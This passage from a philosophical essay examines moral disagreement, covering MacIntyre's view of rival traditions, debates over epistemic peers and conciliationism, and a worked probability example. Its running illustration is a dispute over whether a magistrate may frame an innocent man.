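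This seems to mean that each tradition is judged only by its own standards. Martha Nussbaum, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, asked how people who learn to reason within a tradition can still say, as Aristotle did, that one of its customs is barbaric. MacIntyre's answer was that a tradition can fail by its own standards. Its members may reach what he called an epistemological crisis, in which they can no longer solve problems they consider important and their attempts only produce new contradictions. Sometimes they resolve it with a new idea of their own. Sometimes they learn to think as members of a rival tradition do, and discover that its ideas both solve the problem and explain why their own tradition could not. They then have good reason, by the standards they started with, to admit defeat. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith (2001)* describes such a conversion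 as a gain in understanding rather than an irrational choice.

MacIntyre's favourite examples came from science, such as Galileo's victory over late medieval physics, but slavery provides a moral one. Aristotle held that some people cannot deliberate for themselves and are therefore better off with masters. MacIntyre replied that domination produces the very traits that masters use to justify it. An Aristotelian has to take this reply seriously, because Aristotle taught that people learn to deliberate well through practice, and slaves get little chance to practise. The critic has explained Aristotle's mistake using something Aristotle believed. The reply works well because Aristotle's defence of slavery depended on a claim about what slaves were like. It would not trouble a conqueror who thinks that winning a war entitles him to the losers' labour.

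Ruth could try the same on Saul. She might show that officials who feel free to frame people usually misjudge the consequences, so courts that never consider it save more lives. That would be a failure by Saul's own standard, and her respect for innocence would help to explain it. But he can correct it within his own tradition by advising real magistrates to follow a strict rule, while still saying that this magistrate should break it because he knows that framing the man will work. Saul could then ask Ruth whether she would refuse to frame the man if a million people would die. If she would make an exception, he will say that numbers mattered to her all along. She may reply that an injustice can be unthinkable in ordinary circumstances but not in all circumstances, or she may accept the million deaths. Either answer is uncomfortable, but she need not see either as a failure.

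MacIntyre therefore gives a way to compare outlooks without a neutral standard, provided the losing side already accepts the standard by which it fails. This is much like arguing from a shared premise, except that the premise may be about what counts as a failure rather than what is right. He did not claim that it would settle every dispute, and he accepted that rival traditions might coexist for a long time without either being able to defeat the other.

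Critics have also argued that MacIntyre's theory either conflicts with his own view of rationality or relies on the standards of his tradition. *In defense of the rationality of traditions (2015)* argues that this objection is mistaken. Even if it is, a narrower worry remains, because people can lose an argument in the way MacIntyre describes only if they are willing to think through a rival outlook from the inside, and Anscombe could reasonably have refused to practise thinking like Saul.

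### Trusting our eyes by using our eyes

All these positions use moral judgement to assess moral judgement, but as Vavova pointed out, we can't show that our senses are reliable without using them either. William Alston had argued in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993) that every promising argument for trusting perception is circular in this way. Induction, or reasoning from past patterns to future ones, has the same difficulty. Hume pointed out that its past success gives us reason to expect it to work tomorrow only if induction is reliable. Zagzebski says similarly that even after reflection, we have no guarantee that our vision, memory or admiration is trustworthy, and that we can only use them as conscientiously as possible.

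This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects moral judgement merely because it has no independent proof. Using a faculty to check itself is circular, but the check provides more support if the faculty could have failed it. We learned by looking that we judge colour poorly at dusk, and people who once admired slave-owners for their generosity came to feel differently after admiring some of the slaves who escaped.

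But bad methods can support themselves. A gambler who always expects past patterns to reverse will expect his method to succeed next time because it has failed every time before. The ringleader's outlook can also support itself if he asks only men he admires whether he admires the right men. So our confidence in induction and eyesight must depend on more than the fact that they support themselves.

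Part of the difference is that mistakes about the world harm us whatever we believe. The gambler loses his money, and a man who misjudges the distance to a kerb falls over. Someone with a mistaken moral outlook may suffer for it or prosper, and he can interpret either result by that outlook. Perception also gives nearly everyone the same results, and Saul trusts the optician's plates as much as Ruth does. Nobody we know lives by the gambler's rule, so we rarely have to defend induction to a serious opponent.

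Ruth does have a serious opponent in Saul. Both have reflected, consulted the people they admire and looked for failures in their own traditions, and each still endorses an outlook that condemns the other's verdict. If the framing can't be both wrong and right, this procedure has led at least one of them to a mistaken verdict. Among people as evenly divided as these two, it can lead to the right verdict at most half the time, no better than tossing a coin. Alston faced a similar problem when he defended religious experience by comparing it with perception. He regarded the existence of incompatible religions as the most serious difficulty for his view.

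Disagreement doesn't always have this effect. The encyclopedia's entry on moral epistemology suggests that if moral facts are extremely complex empirical facts, moral disputes may persist for the same reason as disputes about difficult scientific questions. But scientists who disagree about such a question can often agree on an observation that would settle it. Ruth and Saul can't name one, and they already agree about everything that happens in the town.

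The comparison with perception therefore holds better for some moral judgements than for others. When Ruth judges that torturing a child for fun is wrong, nearly everyone who thinks about it agrees with her, including Saul and people from traditions very different from theirs. She can rely on that judgement much as she relies on her eyes in daylight, though she can't prove either reliable without using it. When she judges that the magistrate must let five people die, she knows that careful people using the same methods have reached the opposite conclusion.

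## Who counts as an equally good judge when people disagree

Whether Saul's disagreement should make Ruth less confident depends on how good a judge he is. If he is a poor one, she can note his disagreement and keep her view. If he is as good as she is, she needs some reason to trust her verdict over his. Philosophers have mostly studied this problem using examples from arithmetic, where people can find out afterwards who was right.

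### Dividing a bill

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, describes two friends who finish a restaurant meal, agree to tip 20% and each work out an equal share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, a calculator showed each of them right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Even critics of Christensen's general view tend to agree that the friend who got $43 should become much less sure of that answer and should not think it much more likely than $45.

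Conciliationism is the view that disagreement with a peer, someone as likely as you to be right, requires you to lower your confidence. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends a strict version, on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, even if yours was correct. He imagines that you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and nobody tells you who won. Suppose you could be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed. After a hundred disagreements, you could conclude that you had probably been right in about seventy of them. You would have discovered that you were the better judge merely by comparing your answers with your friend's, which is absurd.

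On Elga's view, if you work out that your share of a modest dinner is $28 and your friend says $280, you can still trust your answer. Even before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right if your friend's answer struck you as insane. But if your friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of you has had to concede about half of such disputes in the past, you should think the two answers equally likely to be right.

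Saul's verdict strikes Ruth as monstrous rather than merely mistaken, so she may hope for the same exception. But Saul finds it monstrous to let five people die when one death would save them, and no independent check, like a calculator in arithmetic, has shown which of them tends to be right when both are appalled.

### Keeping a moral record

Elga counts someone as your peer on a question if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Other philosophers define peers as people with the same evidence and equal intelligence, care and freedom from bias. These definitions can give different results, since a professional mathematician reasons better than most of us but is no more likely to get 4 × 12 right. Cosker-Rowland (2017) prefers a definition like Elga's in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, a survey of the debate.

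Even if Saul were as intelligent, informed and fair as one of Rawls's competent judges, we would not know whether he is as likely as Ruth to be right about the magistrate. So a moral peer is someone you should think is as likely as you are to be right about a moral question, before taking your disagreement about it into account.

The diners know that they are peers because they have checked their old sums. To do the same for Ruth and Saul, someone would have to mark their past moral verdicts. If Ruth does the marking, Saul's score will show only how often he agrees with her. If they mark only the questions on which they now agree, both will get full marks.

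They could instead count how often each has admitted a mistake. Suppose Saul has taken back six moral verdicts in ten years and Ruth has taken back one. Ruth may be the better judge, or just more stubborn. They would learn more from the reasons for the retractions. If Saul keeps condemning people before he has heard the facts, and apologises when he hears them, they can agree that he is hasty. They can use such a record to find out whether someone is careless, but not whether someone gives innocence too much or too little weight.

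### Ann and Beth

Elga thinks people often have a good reason not to count their moral opponents as peers. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even if Ann ignores her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about whether it is permissible, and does not count her as a peer. Beth can reason the same way about Ann.

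One objection to Elga's view is that it would make people give up nearly all their controversial opinions. He replied that the people we count as peers on such matters mostly agree with us already.

Elga considers the objection that Ann is using her own moral view to certify her own judgement. She trusts her judgement about abortion over Beth's because she trusts her judgement about souls and rights, which Beth also disputes. Perhaps she should treat all these questions as one large question and ask how likely Beth is to be right about it. Elga answers that Ann would then have to set aside so much of her outlook that there would be no fact of the matter about how reliable she thought Beth was. He compares this to asking what you think of Jennifer Lopez once you set aside your belief that the Earth exists.

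This reply explains why Ann need not count Beth as a peer, but not why she may dismiss her. Sherman, in *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, objects that being unable to rate an opponent doesn't justify giving her no credit at all. We might just as reasonably presume that people are our peers until we have evidence that they aren't. Sherman thinks Ann should ask what has misled Beth so badly without misleading Ann too. If Ann has no answer, she has no reason to think the mistake is Beth's.

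Ann's low opinion of Beth also resembles the result Elga called absurd in the race case. The two women have disagreed about a series of questions, and Ann has concluded that Beth made most of the mistakes, although nobody has told them the answers. Elga could say that the race judges at first considered each other equally good, whereas Ann never thought that of Beth. But then each woman's rating of the other depends on the outlook she brought to their first conversation.

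### Setting aside more and more

Christensen's independence principle forbids you to rely on the reasoning behind your own view of a disputed question when you assess the reliability of someone who disagrees with you. It is meant to prevent people from certifying themselves as reliable. Without some such principle, a layman could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that his claim is true, they deny it, and they must therefore be wrong. Ruth reasons this way if her only evidence that Saul is a poor judge is his verdict on the magistrate. (Wright's independence condition is a different rule, about how to define the conditions for a best judgement.)

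It is less clear how much reasoning is in dispute. Suppose Ann sets aside only her verdict on abortion and her reasons for it. She still thinks Beth is wrong about souls, infants and rights. She considers this good evidence against Beth's judgement, so she can discount Beth's view on abortion heavily, as Elga describes.

Even if Ann sets aside these related questions as well, she can still consider what she and Beth agree about, such as slavery, torture and keeping promises. She can also ask whether Beth gets her facts right about pregnancy, admits her mistakes, and sticks to her principles when they are inconvenient. On this evidence Beth may look about as good a judge as Ann, and Ann should then give her disagreement considerable weight. Cosker-Rowland thinks this kind of background agreement is enough to make many people who disagree on moral questions peers.

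Suppose Ann sets aside her whole moral outlook. She may still know that Beth is good at mathematics, has excellent manners and writes perceptively about films. But to infer anything about Beth's moral judgement from this, she needs a view about which abilities go with it. Someone who thinks morality is mostly impartial calculation will be impressed by the mathematics, while someone who thinks it is mostly sensitivity to others may be more impressed by the manners. Ann has also set aside her opinion about what morality mostly is, so she has no reason left to think that Beth is her peer or that Beth is the worse judge.

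Beth's disagreement therefore matters most when Ann sets aside a moderate amount. If Ann sets aside very little, she can rate Beth as a worse judge, and if she sets aside nearly everything, she can't rate Beth at all. Someone who wanted to keep her opinions could choose to set aside either very little or nearly everything.

Ruth is less able to do this. She and Saul agree about promises, cruelty and the equal worth of all six lives. The allied questions that divide them, such as whether a doctor may kill a patient to make a serum, concern killing some people to save more. If she sets these aside, most of what remains counts in Saul's favour. This is still weaker evidence than the diners have, because their old sums were of the same kind as the new one, while Ruth and Saul's shared record covers easy questions and none of this kind. She has some reason to think he is her peer, but she can't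 be confident of it.

Philosophers also dispute the principle itself. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to it and proposes a revised version that leaves people more room to keep their opinions. According to *More hope for conciliationism* (2025), the response to conciliationism in general has been largely negative, and critics argue that it relies on false principles about rational belief and violates true ones.

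### When people disagree about almost everything

*Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. One agrees with you about every other moral question, while another is your political opposite and disagrees with you about many of them. The third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about all of them. Intuitively, your like-minded friend's dissent should trouble you most and Clarisse's least. Vavova thinks conciliationism explains this, because the more you disagree with someone, the less basis you have left for judging that person reliable.

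Oddly, Saul would then become easier to ignore if he adopted more shocking opinions. But the same is true of witnesses. If a man tells the police he saw a red car, and then that a dragon was driving it, they will pay less attention to what he says about the car.

Vavova's conclusion depends on what you should do when you have no independent evidence either way. Under one rule, you must revise your belief unless you have independent reason to think yourself the better judge. Vavova rejects this rule, as she did a similar demand in the debate about evolution, because anyone who disputed all your beliefs could then force you to revise them all. She prefers a rule under which you must revise only if you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely to be right. You have no such reason in Clarisse's case.

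Kieran Setiya objected that this leads to another kind of scepticism, because if there is no fact about how reliable you should think Clarisse is, there should also be no fact about how confident you should be in the belief she disputes. Vavova answers that conciliationism covers only one kind of evidence, and that when it doesn't settle what you should believe, other requirements of rationality do. Perhaps you may then keep trusting your original reasons. Vavova admits this seems like "epistemic narcissism", but thinks the stronger rule concedes too much to a sceptic who doubts everything.

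This is a reasonable way to deal with Clarisse, but it does not help Ruth with Saul, because their disagreement is not deep enough. Vavova accepts that philosophers such as Korsgaard and Singer should probably regard each other as peers and suspend judgement about which of their theories is true. She does not find this absurd, because the evidence on such questions is unclear and people often have a personal stake in the answers.

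The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that some theorists give special weight to disputes between professional philosophers, who have reflected systematically. Cosker-Rowland cites a survey of tenured moral philosophers in which 35% favoured duty-based theories, 23% consequentialism, 12% virtue ethics and 30% some other view. If Ruth and Saul consulted these philosophers about the principles behind their own verdicts, neither would find majority support.

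### McGrath on knowledge and experts

Sarah McGrath drew a conclusion about knowledge in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many of our beliefs about hotly disputed moral questions are ones that somebody denies whom we have no more reason to think mistaken than ourselves.
2. A belief that somebody denies in these circumstances is not knowledge.
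3. So many of our beliefs about hotly disputed moral questions are not knowledge.

The diners illustrate the second premise. One of them may have worked out the right share, but until they check, neither seems to know what it is. The argument casts doubt on whether Ruth's belief about the magistrate counts as knowledge, even if that belief is true. Her belief that torturing a child for fun is wrong is unaffected, because almost nobody denies it.

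McGrath's test is easier to meet than Vavova's. Vavova requires a positive reason to think the other person is as good a judge as you, whereas McGrath requires only that you have no better reason to suspect that person than yourself. If you accept McGrath's test, you can't dismiss a stranger just because you know nothing about him.

People can often escape such a deadlock by finding an expert who agrees with them. We can tell which weather forecasters are experts by comparing their past forecasts with the weather. McGrath argued that purely moral questions lack an independent check of this kind. We could check the record of someone who tells the magistrate how the mob will react, but not the record of someone who advises him on whether it is right to give the mob what it wants.

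Cosker-Rowland reports a reply by Jason Decker and Daniel Groll. Some Christians believe that the Earth is a few thousand years old and treat their pastors rather than biologists as the experts on its age. If a biologist points to fossils, they may answer that God planted them. The two sides share no check that both accept, yet biologists know that the Earth is far older.

Decker and Groll are right that knowledge doesn't require a check that every dissenter will accept. But a person who explains fossils in this way probably relies on ordinary physical evidence in the rest of his life and makes an exception for the age of the Earth. Ruth can't accuse Saul of making such an exception. Decker and Groll's reply shows that, even without an agreed check, Ruth might know that the framing is wrong, but it doesn't show that she does.

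*A New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism* criticises a different argument, which starts from moral disagreements that do not come from ignorance, poor reasoning or similar faults. The paper argues that this argument relies on assumptions about knowledge that would make such disagreements impossible. It proposes instead that knowledge requires "adherence", meaning roughly that you would still have believed the truth if your circumstances had been slightly different. Ruth might fail this requirement even if she is right, because a different teacher might have persuaded her of Saul's view.

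### Giving one's own judgement more weight

Ralph Wedgwood argued in *The Moral Evil Demons* (2010) that people may rationally trust their own moral intuitions in a way that they need not trust anyone else's. Ruth's intuition can lead her directly to a belief, while another person's, say Saul's, can influence her only through what she believes about it, for example after he has told her. She can reasonably ask why she should trust Saul, but if she also needed a prior reason to trust each of her own faculties, she could never begin to reason.

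Ruth has to start from her own faculties, even to decide how much weight to give Saul's opinion. But this does not show that she should keep favouring them once she has reason to think he is equally reliable. The diner, too, has direct access only to his own sum. Christensen points out that our own reactions are in one way less useful to us than other people's. If you calculate that you owe $43, learning that a reliable friend also got $43 should make you more confident, because your friend's calculation is a check on yours, but noticing that you got $43 yourself should not.

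Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, argues that the same is true in morals. When a moral opponent gives us a reason to think again, Nguyen says, we do so with the same abilities that the disagreement gave us reason to doubt. Nguyen therefore rejects the common view that we may disregard the disagreement once we have thought again. Ruth may go through her reasons carefully and find them as convincing as ever, but Saul has done the same with his. Nguyen adds that Ruth can take Saul's disagreement seriously without obeying him, because she would be using it to check her own judgement.

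Setiya's *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012) gives extra weight to the evidence rather than to oneself. On his view, the evidence for a moral belief consists of the facts of the case, such as the man's innocence and the five threatened deaths. Whether a person's verdict is justified depends on whether she responds to these facts correctly, not on how strongly the verdict strikes her as true. If Ruth is right about what the facts support, she need not treat Saul's verdict as equally good.

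To support this, Setiya imagines a stranger who agrees with you about everything outside ethics but has shocking moral beliefs. He thinks conciliationism would require you to lose faith in your own, whereas "we should not defer to moral monsters but condemn them". Vavova and Cosker-Rowland reply that conciliationists need not defer to the stranger either, because they have no reason to count him as a moral peer. Cosker-Rowland notes that someone can be as good as you at mental arithmetic but worse at physics.

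One of the shocking beliefs Setiya suggests the stranger might hold is that "we should maximize aggregate happiness, no matter who is trampled on the way". This is close to what Saul thinks, or at least to what Ruth accuses him of thinking, so readers who agree that anyone with this belief is a monster have already sided with Ruth.

### Someone with an abhorrent upbringing

Suppose the ringleader's family taught his son from infancy that the scapegoat's people count for less. This now seems as obvious to the son as it seems to Ruth that the framing is wrong. He has met people who disagree, thought about what they said, and kept his opinion.

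If Wedgwood is right, the son may rationally trust his own intuitions more than theirs. Wedgwood can still say that the son is mistaken and that his upbringing was bad luck. But trusting his own intuitions more makes the son's mistake hard to correct, and Wedgwood's view permits him to do so. Cosker-Rowland quotes a neo-Nazi who said that the greatest gift she inherited from her neo-Nazi father was "to not give a rip about what anybody else thought".

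Setiya's view implies what most of us want it to, that the son's belief is unjustified, because nothing about the scapegoat's people makes their lives worth less. But the son, Ruth and Saul will each apply the view by concluding that the facts support their own belief. The view distinguishes people who respond well to the evidence from people who respond badly, but none of the three can use it to find out which they are.

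Conciliationism might help the son more, depending on what he sets aside. If he follows Ann's example, he will rate outsiders as worse judges because of their views about loyalty and ancestry, which he considers mistaken. If he sets those questions aside too, he may notice that the outsiders keep their promises, admire courage and are horrified when someone hurts his own family. He would then have some reason to listen to them.

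The son may also know ninety-nine neighbours who agree with him. Elga accepts that ninety-nine peers who have judged a question independently should outweigh your own opinion. But if the neighbours all learned their view from the same few preachers, they did not reach it independently, and the son should give their agreement much less weight.

Sherman worries about someone who is right when nearly everyone around her is wrong. If a lone opponent of slavery regarded the people around her as peers, she would apparently have had to give up her opinion. She could answer that her neighbours profited from slavery, and they might admit that such a profit would bias anyone else. In later work that Cosker-Rowland discusses, Sherman suggests that we should not count people as peers if their views are dogmatic, merely conventional or the result of bias, and ours are not. Cosker-Rowland objects that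 many supporters of equality between men and women are dogmatic about it too. And if holding a conventional view counted against someone, an egoist could claim an advantage simply for being unusual.

If the magistrate regards Ruth and Saul as equally good judges, he may be unable to decide whom to believe. Cosker-Rowland considers the principle that it is wrong to do something unless you have justification for believing it is permissible. For example, a police officer at a shooting range should not fire unless she has good reason to think nobody is behind the target. This principle would forbid the magistrate to frame the man. But Saul can say that the magistrate also lacks justification for believing he may let five people die, in which case the principle would also forbid him to refuse to frame the man.

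## How much an intuition counts when others do not share it

The magistrate could treat his advisers' conflicting intuitions as evidence and ask how much each should count. But he would first have to decide whether the evidence is Ruth's moral claim or the fact that this claim seems true to her.

### The claim and its seeming true

Elizabeth Harman (2010), in *Is it Reasonable to "Rely on Intuitions" in Ethics?*, argues that people who complain about philosophers "relying on intuitions" confuse a moral premise with the claim that the premise is intuitive. Peter Singer argued that we should give far more to famine relief, from the premise that a man who passes a drowning child must save her even if he muddies his suit. He did not use as a premise that this is intuitive or that everyone agrees with it, so a survey that found people who disagree would not contradict anything he said.

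Readers who reject a premise can still learn what follows from it. Someone convinced that we needn't give so much to famine relief might accept Singer's reasoning and conclude that the man may keep his suit clean rather than save the drowning child. Saul did much the same when he decided that the doctor should kill a patient to make the serum.

Let p again stand for the claim that the magistrate must not have the innocent man executed. Ruth can use as evidence either p itself or the fact that p seems right to her, and the choice makes little difference while nobody disagrees with her. Once Saul denies p, if each argues from the claim they favour, one of them is arguing from a falsehood. Everyone, including the magistrate, can still accept the facts that p seems right to Ruth and wrong to Saul. To draw any conclusion from these facts, however, the magistrate needs some idea of how reliable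 each adviser is. Ruth can avoid that question by relying on p itself, but then she has nothing to offer a person who doubts p.

Harman's own example is Anne, who believes it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others. Anne learns that many people disagree, including some who have thought about the case for years. Harman takes what she calls a "stark view", that this disagreement does not undermine Anne's belief at all. If the belief was justified before, whatever justified it is still there. Anne may therefore go on believing that pushing the man is wrong, and conclude that the others are mistaken because they deny it.

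This is hard to accept as a general rule. A diner who correctly works out that he owes $43 still has his calculation after his friend says $45, but he now has some reason to suspect he made a mistake. Harman mentions a milder view, on which Anne should become less sure but keep her belief. That seems more plausible and would still allow her to argue from the belief, though it leaves open how much less sure she should become.

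### Working out the effect of a denial

Suppose Ruth is 90% confident of p. Before she hears Saul's verdict, she thinks it 70% likely that he is a sound judge, which here means that he gets questions like this right 80% of the time. Otherwise, she thinks, he does no better than tossing a coin. She also assumes that whether he is sound has nothing to do with whether p is true. If she imagined 1,000 situations that fit these estimates, they would divide as follows:

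| | Situations | Saul denies p in |
|---|---|---|
| p is true and Saul is sound | 630 | 126 (20%) |
| p is true and Saul is guessing | 270 | 135 (50%) |
| p is false and Saul is sound | 70 | 56 (80%) |
| p is false and Saul is guessing | 30 | 15 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 332 |

Saul does deny p, so Ruth can ignore the situations in which he accepts it. Among the 332 that remain, p is true in 261 (126 + 135) and Saul is sound in 182 (126 + 56). His denial should therefore lower her confidence in p from 90% to about 79%, and her confidence that he is sound from 70% to about 55%.

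Saul can make the same calculation about Ruth. Suppose he is 90% confident that p is false and thinks it 70% likely that Ruth is sound. When she asserts p, his confidence that p is false should fall to 79%, and his confidence that she is sound should fall to 55%. Ruth's confidence in p has then fallen from 90% to 79%, and Saul's has risen from 10% to 21%. They are closer to agreeing about p, but each is less confident that the other is sound.

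It is fair for Ruth to lower her opinion of Saul, because his denial of p is a sign that he may be guessing. Given how sure she was of p, she expected a sound judge to deny it 26% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time. How far her opinion of him should fall depends on how sure she was. If she had been undecided about p, she would have had no reason to think less of Saul, and her confidence in p would have dropped from 50% to 29%. If she had been 99% sure, her confidence in p would have dropped only to about 98%, while her confidence in his soundness would have fallen to 49%. If she had thought Saul 90% likely to be right, the same chance she gave herself, she would have ended up at 50% on p, as conciliationists recommend for moral peers.

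Ruth would go wrong if she concluded from p that Saul is a poor judge and then ignored his denial for that reason. She would stay at 90%, but only by using her confidence in p twice, first to discredit him and then to dismiss what he said. The 79% figure comes from her opinion of him before he spoke, as the independence principle requires, and that opinion already includes the possibility that he is guessing. She would make a smaller version of the same mistake if she went back to 90% and recalculated using her new, lower opinion of him, which would give 82%.

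The mistake grows as more people disagree with Ruth. Suppose she meets three dissenters, rates each of them as she first rated Saul, and believes that they made up their minds independently. Her confidence in p should fall to 79%, then 60%, then 38%. If she instead dismisses each dissenter as soon as he disagrees, her confidence will stay at 90% however many she meets, and she will come to believe that the people around her are bad judges.

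### Shared intuitions with a common source

Those figures assume that the dissenters don't make the same mistakes for the same reasons. The assumption matters just as much when people agree. Suppose the magistrate is undecided, and ten townspeople tell him that framing the man seems wrong. He thinks each of them is right about such things 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, each report multiplies the odds in favour of p by 60/40, or 1.5. Ten reports raise the odds from even to about 58 to 1, so he should be about 98% confident. But if all ten repeat what the same schoolteacher taught them, and she is right 60% of the time, he has heard only her opinion and should be 60% confident.

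Real cases usually fall somewhere between these, because people who had the same teacher don't agree about everything. The common source could also be much older than a school. If natural selection gave nearly everyone a horror of killing a companion, then a million people who report this horror may tell us little more than the first thousand did. A common source doesn't make their intuition false or unreliable. A hundred people who read the time from one accurate clock all get the correct time. But we have to find out whether the clock is accurate, and counting the people who read it won't help us do that.

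How we learn of an intuition matters too. Killoren (2012), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, uses this point to defend moral intuition against an argument about slavery. Suppose that most people in history found slavery permissible and were on the whole as good at moral judgement as we are. If we gave each of their intuitions the same weight as our own, we would have to conclude that slavery is probably permissible. Killoren considers this conclusion absurd, so anyone who trusts moral intuitions must find a flaw in the argument.

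Killoren finds it difficult to show that the supporters of slavery were worse judges without assuming that slavery is wrong. They weren't plainly inconsistent. A slave-owner could think it wrong to enslave his mother and right to enslave someone else without being able to explain the difference, just as many people can't explain why they would divert a tram but not push a man in front of it. Slave-owners didn't always lack the relevant facts either. They knew that the people they enslaved could speak English and marry, and they had seen the cruelty themselves. Killoren adds that supporters of slavery may not be a majority after all, because the world's population has grown enormously since most people turned against it.

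Killoren's main reply is that we sometimes have reason to discount the intuitions of people who are just as good at judging as we are. He imagines a psychologist called Alex who searches a crowd of ten thousand such people for ten who find slavery permissible, then introduces them to you. You shouldn't be troubled, because Alex could have found ten even if 99.9% of the crowd thought slavery was wrong. Killoren calls such an encounter "rigged".

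Killoren then argues that evolution, whether biological or cultural, may rig our encounters in a similar way. Suppose a single gene determines what people in two distant tribes feel about slavery. A disease kills everyone in Lisa's tribe who finds slavery permissible, and another disease kills everyone in the other tribe who finds it wrong. When Lisa visits the other tribe, everyone she meets approves of slavery, but she would have found this however many had disapproved before the disease. So she can discount their agreement with one another. Killoren thinks she need not discount her own intuition, because the disease in her tribe let her survive with it but did not cause it.

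This is persuasive about Lisa, who had her intuition before the disease came, but less so about her descendant Rob, whom Killoren treats in the same way. Nobody born into Rob's tribe generations later could have felt otherwise, and the disease would have had this effect whether slavery was right or wrong. Rob seems to have as much reason to discount his own intuition as the other tribe's. He may still have good reasons to condemn slavery, but his inherited intuition adds little to them.

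Killoren also accepts that Rick, a man from the other tribe, could discount Lisa's intuition and keep his own. Rick and Lisa could then agree on all the facts about both diseases and both be justified in holding opposite views of slavery. Killoren admits this is counterintuitive, but he thinks it is defensible because each of them learned about the other's intuition in a rigged way.

His defence doesn't cover people whose intuitions come from the same process as one's own. He concedes that members of the Ku Klux Klan may belong to his own culture, so he might have to give their intuitions the same weight as his, and he takes comfort in how few of them there are. Ruth and Saul probably belong to the same culture too. Ruth would learn very little from Saul's dissent if a lecturer had searched the whole university for someone to argue with her, but she couldn't discount it for that reason if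 she just happened to sit next to him.

### Sidgwick's tests and Huemer's ranking

If we could tell which intuitions are most trustworthy, we would not have to give them all the same weight. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, proposed four tests in *The Methods of Ethics*, which first appeared in 1874. A claim that seems self-evident deserves our full confidence only if:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
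2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other claims we find self-evident.
4. Other competent people agree with it.

Sidgwick based his last test on the idea that truth is the same for everyone. He thought that if someone denies what you affirm, and you have no more reason to suspect that person of error than yourself, you should suspend judgement for the time being. McGrath's argument about moral knowledge relies on a very similar condition.

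None of these tests mentions a moral view, but Sidgwick used them to reach one. He argued that the rules of ordinary morality fail when we try to make them precise. Everyone agrees that we should keep our promises, but people disagree about promises that depended on a misunderstanding or have become useless to the person who received them. He thought some much more abstract principles pass the tests, such as that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's, and he built his utilitarianism on them.

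The demand for precision therefore counts against people like Ross, who believed in several duties that have no exact weights. That seems unfair, because a vague claim can be true. Parents should look after their children even though nobody can say exactly how much. The demand doesn't count against Anscombe, whose ban on executing the innocent has no exceptions to argue about. If Ruth adopts that ban and Saul adopts the rule of saving the most lives, each has a principle that is precise, survives reflection and fits their other beliefs. But both principles fail the test of agreement, because Ruth and Saul each reject the other's. Sidgwick's own principles arguably fail it too. He found it almost as evident that a person has reason to put their own happiness first, and could never reconcile this with utilitarianism.

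In *Revisionary intuitionism*, Michael Huemer (2008) proposes ranking intuitions by how likely they are to have been distorted. Critics complain that moral intuitions reflect instincts, personal interests and emotions. Huemer suggests using these complaints to find the intuitions least open to them, instead of giving up on intuition. He thinks these will often be abstract, formal intuitions, and that we should usually prefer them to intuitions about concrete situations. Formal intuitions are about how evaluations fit together, not which things are good or bad. One example is that "worse than" is transitive, which it is hard to see how emotions or interests could lead anyone to believe.

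Formal claims alone can't decide between Ruth and Saul, because both can rank outcomes consistently and treat like cases alike. The ranking of intuitions favours Saul only if it extends to abstract claims that are not formal, such as that more deaths are worse than fewer. Ruth's intuition is about a man on a scaffold and comes with a good deal of emotion. Huemer expects his approach to overturn much of common-sense morality, which Ruth relies on.

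Ruth can reply that abstract claims can mislead us too, because we may find one attractive only because we haven't noticed what it implies. "Always do what has the best results" seems harmless until we apply it to the magistrate. Some philosophers rank general claims above particular ones, and Harman replies that a survey would find plenty of disagreement about general claims too. This is probably true, and it answers anyone who prefers general claims because people agree on them. But Huemer bases his ranking on how open intuitions are to distortion, and people can disagree about a claim even when nothing has distorted their view of it.

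Whether a factor distorts an intuition can also be a moral question, as it was with Parfit's distorting influences. Ruth's horror distorts her view of the execution only if the execution is less horrible than it seems to her.

### Reflective equilibrium and the prejudices put into it

In reflective equilibrium, the method that Rawls developed from his earlier procedure, when a general principle conflicts with a considered judgement, you revise whichever you are less willing to keep, and you continue until they all fit together. Norman Daniels distinguished a narrow version, which uses only judgements and principles, from a wide version, which also includes background theories, such as theories about what people are like and what a society needs morality for. In the wide version you also consider the arguments for rival principles, so you may end up with a very different sense of justice from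 the one you started with.

In *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, Weissbord defends Rawls against three critics who thought his method just gives people back the moral views they started with. Singer suggested that many of our starting judgements come from "discarded religious systems" and "warped views of sex and bodily functions". Richard Brandt said that holding a belief firmly makes it no better than fiction, and asked why one coherent set of fictions should be better than another. He wrote that the method may be "no more than a reshuffling of moral prejudices". Hare objected that Rawls invited his readers into "a cosy unanimity" and then treated their agreement as support for his theory. Hare thought moral agreement should come at the end of an argument, and that at the beginning people need to agree only about facts, logic and what the parties want.

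Daniels answers that the method privileges no judgement, since you can revise any of them. That is a fair reply to the charge that the method protects isolated prejudices. A man who thinks it disgusting for people of different races to marry may find that this judgement conflicts with nearly everything else he believes about fairness, and give it up. But the ringleader's principles, his view of history and his judgements about particular cases all support one another, so he might adjust them for years without ever concluding that the scapegoat's people count equally.

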